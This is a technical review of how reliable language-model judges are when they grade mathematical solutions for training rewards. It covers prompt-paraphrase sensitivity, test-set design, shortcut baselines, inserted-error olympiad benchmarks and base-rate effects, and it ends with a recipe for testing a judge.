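Suppose two judges each score 200 mathematical solutions under two paraphrases of a prompt. One judge always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated exactly. It accepts 100 solutions under wording A. Under wording B, it rejects 20 of those 100, and its other verdicts stay the same.

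The other judge is noisy. It always accepts 40 of the solutions and always rejects 60. The remaining 100 are borderline, and it accepts each of them with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. Two runs of the same wording agree on a borderline solution with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A run under A and a run under B agree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| | Steady judge | Noisy judge (on average) |
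|---|---|---|
| Accepted under A | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted under B | 80 | 80 |
| Self-agreement | 200 of 200 (100%) | 152 of 200 (76%) |
| Agreement between wordings | 180 of 200 (90%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Difference | −10 points | −2 points |

Rewording the prompt removes 20 rewards in both cases, but the noisy judge looks five times as stable. Its two agreement counts differ by only four solutions, and chance alone typically moves each count by about five, so in practice it might look perfectly stable.

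The reason is that the measure squares the change. If the judge accepts a solution with probability p under one wording and q under the other, that solution contributes −(p − q)² on average, which is the yes-or-no case of a formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give. A verdict that always flips contributes −1, while a shift from 0.6 to 0.4 contributes only −0.04. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat differences smaller than 2 points as unimportant in practice. But a wording that made every solution 14 percentage points less likely to be accepted would produce a difference of just under 2 points, and a trainer would care about that drop in acceptance.

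Acceptance rates are therefore worth comparing as well. They can't replace the agreement figures, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the steady judge rejected 10 solutions it used to accept and accepted 10 it used to reject, its acceptance rate would stay the same while 20 rewards changed.

The same illusion appears in the real data. When the task was to rate summaries from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B always gave the same rating when the wording was repeated, but only 66.8% of its ratings stayed the same when the wording was paraphrased, a difference of −33.2 points. For one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 63.0% of ratings stayed the same with repeated wording and 62.8% with paraphrased wording, a difference of −0.2 points. The differences alone would favor DeepSeek, even though more than a third of its ratings changed between runs with the same wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues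 therefore don't interpret a result if agreement under repeated wording is below 90%, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

Judges of mathematics may often fall below that line. JudgeSense ran all but one of its judges at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. It limited responses to 1,024 tokens at most and switched off reasoning where the provider allowed it. Mahdavi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at temperature 1.0, and it wrote more than 12,000 tokens for a typical proof, so its runs have far more opportunity to diverge.

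The software used to run the judge also affects the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that handles the calls to the model, and sent the items in batches of fifty. The model's self-agreement on the summaries fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge had become less reliable.

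### What JudgeSense found

JudgeSense has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Each of its four tasks has five wordings, and each item appears under two of them. One pair, for example, uses "factually correct" in one wording and "accurate" in the other. The study ran 25 judges through six providers. The table gives the average difference for each task, excluding results with low self-agreement.

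| Task | Possible answers | Items | Difference | Cost above 2 points when judges are grouped by developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | −18.1 points | Yes |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | Yes or no | 250 | −5.7 points | Yes |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 130 | −4.5 points | Not established |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 250 | −3.4 points | Not established |

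None of these tasks is mathematical. The closest is probably the question about factual correctness, but there the judge only has to assess a single statement, not follow an argument. The percentages therefore don't show how many verdicts on proofs a paraphrase would change.

The results in the last column depend on how the analysis treats judges trained by the same company. Eight companies trained the 25 judges, and Alibaba trained seven of them. Models from one company share training data and methods, so seven Alibaba models that react the same way to a paraphrase are not seven independent pieces of evidence. If the analysis treats every judge as independent, the loss from rewording exceeds 2 points on all four tasks. If it groups the judges by company, it no longer supports that conclusion for the two A-or-B tasks. Rewording still appears to change some verdicts on those tasks, but the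 loss may be too small to matter.

Coherence shows the largest difference of the four partly because it is rated on a five-point scale, which gives a judge more chances to give different ratings than a scale with two options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the difference shrank from −18.1 to −7.4 points but was still the largest. Most disagreements on the five-point scale were by a single point.

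Proof marks from 0 to 7 would probably look unstable for the same reason if a trainer counted exact matches. That wouldn't make them worse than yes-or-no verdicts, which can hide a change in the judge's leaning that a finer scale would reveal. The average change in the mark is more informative than the share of marks that stay the same.

A larger judge didn't reliably help. In the Qwen3 family, the differences for the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were −6.0, −4.2 and −4.4 points on factual correctness, and −3.2, −0.4 and −3.6 on relevance. This comparison covers only three fairly small models from one family, and the study included no OpenAI models and left out several flagship models because of their cost. Still, a trainer can't assume that a larger judge will make this test unnecessary.

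Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of the benchmark after review, and its faults are easy to repeat in a test of a reward prompt. It had only 75 items, which they had written into the code but described as taken from existing benchmarks. In the comparison tasks, the correct option always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One wording of the factual question reversed the meaning of the answers, so that "yes" meant there was an error, and a judge that understood both wordings would seem to contradict itself. A test of a mathematical reward prompt would make the same mistake if it compared "Is the solution correct?" with "Does the solution contain an error?" and the parser counted "yes" as acceptance both times.

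The withdrawn version also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but it based this on three judges from one company. With 25 judges, task and judge mattered about equally.

No independent person or model checked that the 40 pairs in the new version are true paraphrases. Automatic checks confirmed only that both wordings in a pair ask for the same set of answers and don't reverse their meaning, so some pairs could still set slightly different thresholds, as the third pair of mathematical instructions does.

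### Evidence from mathematics

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies that differed in much more than wording, using four open-weight judges in 27 languages. The judges scored translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5. Seven of the strategies applied to mathematics, including plain instructions, instructions with scored examples, a request to reason step by step, and instructions translated into the language of the solution.

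In the analysis of the mathematics scores, the choice of judge accounted for 22.2% of the variation, the strategy for only 3.6%, and the combination of judge and strategy for another 29.7%. The large share for the combination means that a strategy that raises one judge's scores may leave another judge's scores unchanged or lower them. Across all the tasks, the strategies had similar effects on the two Qwen judges (a correlation of 0.82), but their effects on Google's Gemma 3 were almost unrelated to those on the other three judges. The similarity between the two Qwen judges supports the decision in JudgeSense to group judges by company.

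The mathematical part of the study is small, with 160 solutions to school-level problems, eight in each of 20 languages. Nobody compared the judges' scores for these solutions with human scores. All 160 are correct reference solutions, so a judge that gave every one a 5 would look ideal. The results can show whether a judge is too harsh on correct work, but not whether a strategy leads it to accept wrong solutions.

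Gemma's low scores under plain instructions may also have inflated the 29.7%. They averaged only 2.90 for these correct solutions, while its scores under the other strategies were in line with those of the other judges. The differences between languages also need caution, because they are based on only eight English solutions. English solutions scored 0.54 points higher on average than solutions in low-resource languages under step-by-step reasoning, but 0.79 points lower under English instructions that told the judge not to penalise other languages.

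Mahdavi and colleagues come closer to testing whether wording changes the scores given to proofs. They ran the strict GIMO prompt and two variants of it, with the results below. The 204 competition proofs and the 429 expert-scored proofs are the same sets as in earlier sections.

| Judge | Prompt | 204 proofs: precision | 204 proofs: recall | 429 proofs: precision | 429 proofs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
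| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 94% | 45% | 95% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Variant 1 | 96% | 54% | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Variant 2 | 95% | 55% | 95% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 58% | 87% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | Variant 1 | 56% | 89% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | Variant 2 | 55% | 89% | 74% | 58% |

Both variants raised GPT-OSS-120B's recall on the competition proofs by about ten points without lowering precision, but they made almost no difference on the expert-scored proofs. With Qwen3-30B, they made little difference on either set.

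The appendix includes the full text of GIMO but not of its variants. The variants may only paraphrase GIMO, or they may relax its standard slightly, so the ten-point difference isn't evidence that wording alone affects GPT-OSS-120B's scores.

The ten points also represent very few proofs. With another prompt in the same study, Qwen3-30B accepted nearly all the correct competition proofs, but only 16.65% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Even if it accepted all 204 proofs, at most 34 of them were correct, so ten points of recall is at most three or four proofs. The effect disappeared on the expert-scored set, which contains about 94 correct proofs by the estimate in an earlier section. The variants most likely changed the verdict on a handful of proofs near the judge's threshold. Since Gemini wrote most of the correct competition proofs, those few may also share a style.

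Results for five more prompts, which Mahdavi and colleagues identify only by number, show how much the choice of test set matters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the five prompts performed almost equally well on the competition proofs, with precision between 45% and 48% and recall between 97% and 100%. On the 19 final-answer problems, the judge accepted between 33% and 49% of the solutions with right answers, depending on the prompt, and between 7% and 9% of those with wrong answers, calculated in the same way as the earlier false-positive rates.

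Qwen3-30B's results on the final-answer problems look more like a change of threshold. It accepted 64% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones under the strictest of the five prompts, and 82% and 62% under the most lenient. Discrimination barely differed, with d′ at 0.56 and 0.58. Here too, the prompts may state different standards. But a trainer who had tested them only on the competition proofs would have seen the model accept nearly every correct proof under each prompt, and might have concluded that the choice of prompt hardly affected recall.

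### Is the sensitivity only an artifact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 prompt templates. They then scored the responses in two ways. One used fixed rules, such as matching the answer to an expected format or comparing the probabilities of the multiple-choice options. The other used a judge model that saw the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it.

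Under rule-based scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a multiple-choice science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge model, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open-weight models also became far more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Many of the answers that the rules marked wrong were right but in an unexpected form, much like those that rule-based mathematical checkers reject.

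The judge model's advantage almost disappeared on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with final answers. The rule-based checker for MATH simplified expressions and tested whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were about as consistent as the judge model's (0.959 compared with 0.965). A well-built checker therefore removes most of this artifact without a judge.

These results concern the prompts for the models under test. The judge's instructions stayed the same apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if a judge model handles the variation in the answers, researchers still have to measure how much its verdicts depend on its instructions. They add that their judges choose from a few fixed answers, so an overly rigid matching rule can't inflate their estimates.

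The first part of the reply is convincing, and the second holds for most of Bellibatlu and colleagues' results. The exception is the relevance task, where the parser couldn't read 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. Their method counts an unreadable response as a disagreement, so part of the apparent effect came from formatting, the kind of artifact that Hua and colleagues describe. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed this and don't treat the result as evidence about wording.

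Individual results can also change while the averages stay stable. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates. For 32% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the benchmark's rankings hardly moved. Someone comparing models can ignore changes that cancel out, but someone training a model can't, because each solution receives its own reward.

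A judge that compares a final answer with a known one can handle many forms of answer. But neither study varied the instructions of a judge that has to check a proof, so the dispute leaves open whether rewording a reward prompt would change that judge's scores.

### How to run the test

A reasonable test uses 200 solutions and five wordings, with four verdicts per solution under each wording, for 4,000 judgements. This would take about 51 million tokens if the judgements were as long as GPT-OSS-120B's average on the expert-scored proofs with the OPC prompt. A smaller test of the same solutions, with three wordings and two verdicts under each, would take 1,200 judgements and about 15 million tokens, and should still detect large effects.

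1. *Write the wordings.* Keep the current prompt and write four paraphrases of its instructions. Leave the material, its order and the output format exactly as they are. Then have two people with mathematical training say which verdict each wording requires on about ten awkward solutions, for example one with a harmless slip, one that skips a routine expansion and one with a step that is hard to confirm. Rewrite any paraphrase that calls for a different verdict.
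2. *Choose the solutions.* Take them from the current policy, with one solution per problem if possible, since verdicts on solutions to the same problem are likely to change together. If nearly all the solutions are hopeless, the judge will reject them under every wording and the test will prove nothing. In that case, add solutions from a stronger model until the current prompt accepts roughly a third to two-thirds of them.
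3. *Run the judge as in training.* Use the same model, temperature, token limit and software, and mix the wordings in random order.
4. *Compare the results.* Calculate the acceptance rate, the self-agreement and the share of unreadable responses for each wording, and the agreement between each paraphrase and the current prompt. If self-agreement is below 90%, rely on the acceptance rates and on how often the judge accepted each solution under each wording.

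With 200 solutions and four verdicts, the change in the acceptance rate has a margin of error of about four points for both of the invented judges. With only one verdict, the noisy judge's margin would be about seven points. A sensible rule is to investigate any paraphrase that moves the acceptance rate by more than five points, or whose agreement with the current prompt is more than five points below self-agreement. The five-point limit is a practical choice, close to the smallest change that a test of this size can detect. Detecting a two-point change reliably would take around 1,000 solutions, even if only 5% of verdicts changed. With four paraphrases, one may exceed the limit by chance, so the paraphrase with the largest difference is worth retesting on 200 new solutions.

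When the judge gives marks from 0 to 7, the trainer can compare average marks instead of acceptance rates. If the marks will be used for GRPO, the ranking of solutions within each problem matters more than the average mark, so the test needs several solutions per problem.

If a paraphrase changes the scores, it is best to start by examining the solutions whose verdicts changed. They may have something in common, such as an unproved but standard lemma, which would mean that the prompt doesn't specify how to treat it, and adding a sentence may fix this. If there is no pattern, the trainer can spread the repeated verdicts over several wordings. Five verdicts from five paraphrases take the same amount of compute as five from one prompt, and the reward then depends less on any one wording.

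In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, the effect of a strategy depended strongly on the judge, so a result for one judge doesn't carry over to another. The test has to be rerun whenever the judge model changes, or when the policy has improved enough that its solutions no longer resemble the 200 in the test.

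## Testing whether the scores track correctness

A judge's scores can be stable but wrong. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 graded one olympiad solution 16 times and gave it 7 out of 7 every time, but the human grade was 0. Detecting an error like this requires a test set of solutions that people have already graded, because rerunning or rewording the prompt can't expose it.

### What a test set needs

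The labels have to be more accurate than the judge. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10% of the proofs separately, and the two agreed on 90.4% of them. Mahdavi and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy of a human grader, but it is only the rate at which two graders agree. If each grader makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

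0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. A single grader is then right about 95% of the time, and a perfect judge would match only about 95% of the labels. Of the 292 proofs in the corpus's test set, about 15 would have the wrong label. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than Grok 4 on this set, a difference of three proofs, so the result says little about which is the better judge.

The true error rate may be above 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and when both graders miss a subtle error, they agree.

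Wrong labels distort the results most when correct solutions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and graders mislabel 5% of each kind. The graders then label about 95 proofs correct, but half of those are wrong, so a perfect judge would appear to have a recall of only 50%. A second expert could fix most of the errors by checking just those 95 proofs. Rechecking only the proofs where the judge and the label disagree would make the judge look more accurate than it is, because it would remove the labelling errors that count against the judge and keep the ones that count in its favour.

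The set also needs correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, written by several models. Otherwise a judge can do well by recognising which model wrote a solution. Suppose the set has 100 solutions from a strong model, 70 of them correct, and 100 from a weak model, 20 of them correct. A judge that accepts everything in the strong model's style and rejects the rest has R = 70/90 ≈ 0.78 and F = 30/110 ≈ 0.27. Its d′ is about 1.37, which is higher than the 1.14 of Qwen3-30B with the General Summary prompt on the expert-scored proofs, even though it doesn't check any of the mathematics. Calculating R and F separately for each source shows that the judge doesn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, because both rates are 1 for the strong model's solutions and 0 for the weak model's.

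Using official solutions as the correct examples creates the same shortcut, because they share a polished style and almost none are wrong. Correct solutions from a stronger model are a better choice, as long as the set also includes wrong solutions from that model.

The test set should also include the policy's own solutions, especially if the policy and the judge are related. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four judges that had also written proofs, and three of them were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human label on 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own. The groups of proofs are probably too small to measure the size of this effect, but anyone using one model as both policy and judge shouldn't rely on a test made only of other models' solutions.

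Finally, the share of correct solutions in the test should be close to the share among the solutions the judge will score in use. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues chose competitions on which they expected models to succeed about half the time, and 36% of the test proofs are correct. They weren't trying to match training on hard problems. A trainer can still use R and F to calculate the precision for a different share, but only if the wrong solutions in the test come from problems as hard as those in training.

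### High scores without reading the argument

Mahdavi and colleagues tested how well a program could do on the Open Proof Corpus without assessing any mathematics. They used a small model to turn each problem and proof into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. They also wrote a rule by hand that marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, the rule marks the proof as correct only if the proof contains "---".

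| Method | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| Second human grader (on the double-graded proofs) | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% |
| Classifier on embeddings | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| "Triangle" rule | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4% |
| Rejecting every proof (calculated) | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

Both methods rely on imbalances in the data. Models often get geometry wrong, so rejecting every proof about triangles often gives the right verdict. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote more correct proofs than the others did, and they separate the sections of a proof with "---", so a proof that contains "---" is more likely to be correct.

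The rule scores only one point more than rejecting every proof, which scores 64% because 36% of the proofs are correct. Its place in the table mainly shows how weak Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 were as judges. The classifier is more worrying, because it scores 11 points above rejecting every proof and nearly 5 above Claude Sonnet 4.

A score of 75% on this set is no evidence that a judge can follow a proof, though these results don't show that the judge models use the shortcuts. A classifier of this kind takes little compute to train, so it is worth training one on part of any new test set. If its accuracy on the rest is close to the judge's, the set needs better balance.

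Mahdavi and colleagues built their set of 19 final-answer problems partly for this reason, keeping problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but less than 70% of the time. Recognising the type of problem doesn't help a judge if each problem has equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in the judges' decisions. They gave judges two solutions to the same problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions from simple linguistic features, such as sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

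Stephan and colleagues also looked at the cases with exactly one correct solution. When the generally stronger model had written it, the best judges' accuracy was sometimes close to 100%. When the weaker model had written it, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues infer that judges favour stronger models, perhaps because these models write more convincingly. But the judges may instead have made the same mistake as the stronger model, since a problem that only the weaker model solves probably contains a trap. The success of the linguistic features is also ambiguous, because style reveals which model wrote a solution, and stronger models are right more often.

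The judges in that study, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are now several generations old. The later studies discussed here don't repeat the prediction, but they offer evidence about the role of style. Ma and colleagues found that o3 overrated polished proofs with fundamental errors when it had no reference or marking scheme. But in a 2026 study described below, most of the judge's large errors remained after researchers rewrote students' solutions in a standard style, so style seems to be a weakness but not the main one.

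### Olympiad solutions with inserted errors

Ospanov and colleagues built a test set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by choosing target grades at random and inserting errors to match. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two human annotators gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%.

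The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (κ). It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. The two annotators' grades had a κ of 0.76. Each judge graded the solutions under two conditions, one with no extra material and one with both a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows some of the results, using the most common grade from 16 attempts. A positive bias again means the judge scored too high on average.

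| Judge | κ: no material → both | Bias: no material → both |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.49 → 0.65 | −1.08 → +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.42 → 0.63 | −1.35 → −0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.62 | −0.56 → +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (thinking) | 0.40 → 0.52 | −0.13 → +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 → 0.48 | −0.25 → +1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 → 0.45 | +1.58 → +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 → 0.30 | −0.31 → +1.81 |
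| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 → 0.28 | −1.00 → +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 → 0.06 | +1.27 → +3.04 |

The extra material helped the best judges and hurt several others. It also made every judge in the table except Gemini 3 Pro score more generously, whereas a marking scheme reduced overly high scores in the study by Ma and colleagues.

The case studies suggest that a marking scheme can raise scores by leading a judge to give credit for steps that rely on an error. One solution to the sixth problem defines the wrong graph and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, to it. The human grade was 0. Without extra material, GPT-5 mini gave the solution an average of 0.75 and called the first step a fatal flaw. With the marking scheme, it still rejected the definition of the graph but gave partial credit for the later steps that relied on it, and the average rose to 5.62. Kimi K2.5 also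 gave its 16 perfect scores to a solution to this problem. Without the scheme, it gave that solution an average of 0.69 and listed six major faults.

A solution with inserted errors still has every part that the scheme mentions, in the expected order, so a judge that checks whether each part is present will find nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues used proofs that models had attempted themselves, which are more likely to lack some parts entirely. The form of the verdict may also matter, because the judges marked each item separately when they had the scheme and gave a single overall mark when they didn't. Ospanov and colleagues describe the problem as one of smaller models, but Kimi K2.5 is among the larger open-weight models.

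Changing the template made less difference than changing the judge. Ospanov and colleagues gave four judges both kinds of material under three published templates:

| Template | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: κ | Bias | Kimi K2.5: κ | Bias | Gemini 3 Pro: κ | Bias | Qwen3.5-27B: κ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| ProofGrader | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.41 | +1.89 |
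| ProofAutoGrader | 0.55 | −1.06 | 0.26 | +2.34 | 0.44 | +1.49 | 0.38 | +1.93 |

MathArena asks for points and a reason for each item in the scheme, and includes an example of a graded solution. ProofGrader, from Ma and colleagues, asks for an overall mark and a list of errors. ProofAutoGrader warns the judge that olympiad standards are extremely high, and its general guidelines describe only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7. The warning didn't make the three generous judges stricter. They scored slightly higher than under MathArena, possibly because they gave a 6 to proofs that deserved a 4 or 5, which the general guidelines don't describe. With only 48 solutions, differences this small may be due to chance.

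Voting didn't help much either. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so there was little random error for a vote to remove.

Asking the judge a different question did help. In the MABGrader method, the model writes the best defence it can of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how well each defence holds up against the solution. An algorithm directs 16 such ratings towards the grades that look most promising. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's κ rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and its bias fell from +1.38 to +0.34. The algorithm seems to matter little. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times gave a κ of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full method, which needs fewer ratings. Part of the improvement probably comes from a higher threshold for awarding marks, because ties go to the lower grade. The method needs a reference and a marking scheme, and it takes at least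 24 calls per solution, so using it as a training reward would take a lot of compute.

The study's results also depended heavily on the test set. With thinking turned off, Qwen3.5-9B had a κ of 0.02 on olympiad solutions with inserted errors, even with both kinds of material, but 0.70 on ProofBench, the dataset from Ma and colleagues. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.80. Someone who tested the smaller model only on ProofBench might have concluded that it was a usable judge.

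Inserted errors can show whether a judge notices a specific kind of flaw, since the tester knows where each one is, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the judge will accept the policy's wrong solutions, because the policy makes its own kinds of mistakes. Inserted errors are also fairly easy to produce. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors and revise its work until the solution matched a target grade. When experts checked 50 of the results, 83% of the grades were within one point of their own.

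### Students' solutions and models' solutions

A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on students' exam answers and on model-written answers to the same 14 high-school problems, which covered topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Each problem had 16 student answers, and weaker and stronger models imitating students wrote another 224 answers in total. Experts graded both sets in the same way. The judges received the problem, the answer and a reference solution with a marking scheme, and had to reason before giving a score.

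| Judge | Exact score: models' answers | Exact score: students' answers | Off by 2 points or more: models' answers | Off by 2 points or more: students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work. The marking scheme was clear enough to apply consistently. When a second person regraded 50 of the student answers, 82% of the scores were identical and none differed by two points or more.

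Better instructions didn't close the gap. Mao and colleagues tried telling the judge to follow the student's line of thought before scoring, adding a separate verification phase, and having several copies of the judge vote. The share of exact scores stayed between 35% and 39%, and large errors became slightly more common with all three. For Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the share stayed below 40% even when the prompt included two graded answers to the same problem.

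Untidy presentation doesn't explain much of the gap either. The researchers rewrote 72 answers that the judge had misscored by at least two points, putting them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them.

Mao and colleagues think the students' reasoning itself is unfamiliar to the judges. When represented as embeddings, the errors in models' answers formed tight clusters, while the students' errors were more spread out. A small language model also found the students' faulty steps harder to predict. For each passage, the researchers recorded the highest probability this small model gave to any part of the next step, which averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. Because these are group averages, they don't establish that unpredictable steps cause the grading errors.

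Transcription errors are a simpler possible explanation that the study doesn't fully rule out. Software transcribed and corrected the students' handwritten answers, while the models' answers needed no transcription. Mao and colleagues removed answers that the software had garbled badly enough to affect the grade, but some smaller errors may have survived, and rewriting the text afterwards wouldn't repair them.

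Mao and colleagues examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors and found that the most common type was giving credit for work that followed a mistake when the human graders gave none. The judge was also often too lenient about gaps in logic. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead found a judge that was too harsh in a university course. The study compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same grade for the quality of the solution 87% of the time, but o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants only 67% of the time. It often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

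The model is old and the sample is small, but several of the disagreements concern conventions that the assistants knew from the course and that the prompt could have stated. It is worth reading some of the solutions a judge scored wrongly before concluding that it can't follow the mathematics, because it may have been applying a different standard.

Most trainers use a judge on models' solutions, so the poor results on students' work don't apply to them directly. But those results mean that reliably graded exam scripts, which a school or competition might already have, are a poor substitute for the policy's own solutions when testing a judge. In *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro was more than twice as likely to make a large error on students' work as on models' answers.

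### When almost every solution is wrong

The clearest example of a misleading accuracy figure comes from GPT-5's grading of 48 olympiad proofs, all of which were wrong. GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, so its accuracy was 41/48, or 85% (the paper prints 87.2%). Mahdavi and colleagues were using it only as a grader while they compared several ways of generating and selecting proofs with GPT-OSS-120B on two hard problems.

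The same judge could produce both this result and the very different 89.3% that GPT-5 scored on the Open Proof Corpus. Suppose its false-positive rate is always 7/48, or about 14.6%, and its recall is 95%. The recall figure is an assumption, because recall can't be measured on a set with no correct proofs. The table shows what happens as the share of correct solutions changes.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Accuracy | Precision |
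|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 0% |
| 1% | 86% | 6% |
| 5% | 86% | 26% |
| 36% (as in the Open Proof Corpus test set) | 89% | 79% |

Accuracy hardly changes, while precision goes from useless to fairly good. At 36%, the calculated accuracy is within half a point of GPT-5's actual score on the corpus. The judge may therefore have been no worse on the two hard problems than on the corpus, but on the hard problems it had no correct proofs to accept.

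The 14.6% is a rough figure. Even if the 48 proofs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%, and the uncertainty is larger because proofs for the same problem often share mistakes. Some of the methods under comparison also generate many proofs and keep the ones that a judge model prefers, so those proofs were probably more persuasive than the model's average. That makes the test harder than grading random attempts, but closer to using a judge to pick the best of many proofs.

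Neither a reference solution nor majority voting solved the problem, and results on the Open Proof Corpus were similar. Adding a correct solution to the prompt changed GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0%. Changes for seven other judges ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points, none of them significant. Majority voting raised GPT-5's accuracy by 1.5 points. If the false-positive rate is 15%, a gain of that size would still leave far too many wrong proofs among those accepted when only 1% or 5% of all proofs are correct.

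### How far to trust a judge

On some tasks, judges are already about as good as people. With majority voting, GPT-5 matched 90.8% of the labels in the Open Proof Corpus. If its mistakes are independent of the graders', its true error rate is just under 5%, the same as one human grader's. Judges are even better when they only have to check a final answer against a known one. GPT-OSS-120B accepted almost no wrong answers on that task. A good judge is probably accurate enough to compare final answers, or to filter proofs when a third or more are correct.

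The evidence against judges comes mostly from hard proofs, where correct solutions are rare or the errors are subtle. These are also the proofs for which a trainer would most like to use a judge, because people grade them slowly and there is no final answer to compare. If 1% of the proofs were correct, a human grader with a 5% error rate would also accept about five wrong proofs for every correct one. But people can spend longer on the few proofs that pass, or give them to a second expert who may notice something different, while repeated runs of one judge tend to miss the same errors.

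All of these results concern models that newer ones have replaced. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, and even the newest judges in the two 2026 benchmarks, such as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, have successors. Current models are much better at mathematics and probably make fewer errors as judges, but a model's general strength does not reliably predict how well it grades. GPT-5.2 made large errors on students' answers far more often than Qwen 3.5 Plus did, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human grades on the olympiad solutions less well than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did (κ of 0.45 versus 0.64, with both kinds of material). The published error rates are therefore most useful as a reason to test the judge one plans to use.

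For hard problems, that test has to be large. Suppose 5% of the policy's solutions are correct, the judge's recall is 95%, and the trainer wants 90% of the accepted solutions to be correct. The false-positive rate then has to be below about 0.6%. To show this with 95% confidence, the test needs about 540 wrong solutions, ideally to different problems, and the judge has to reject them all. If it accepts even one, the test needs more.

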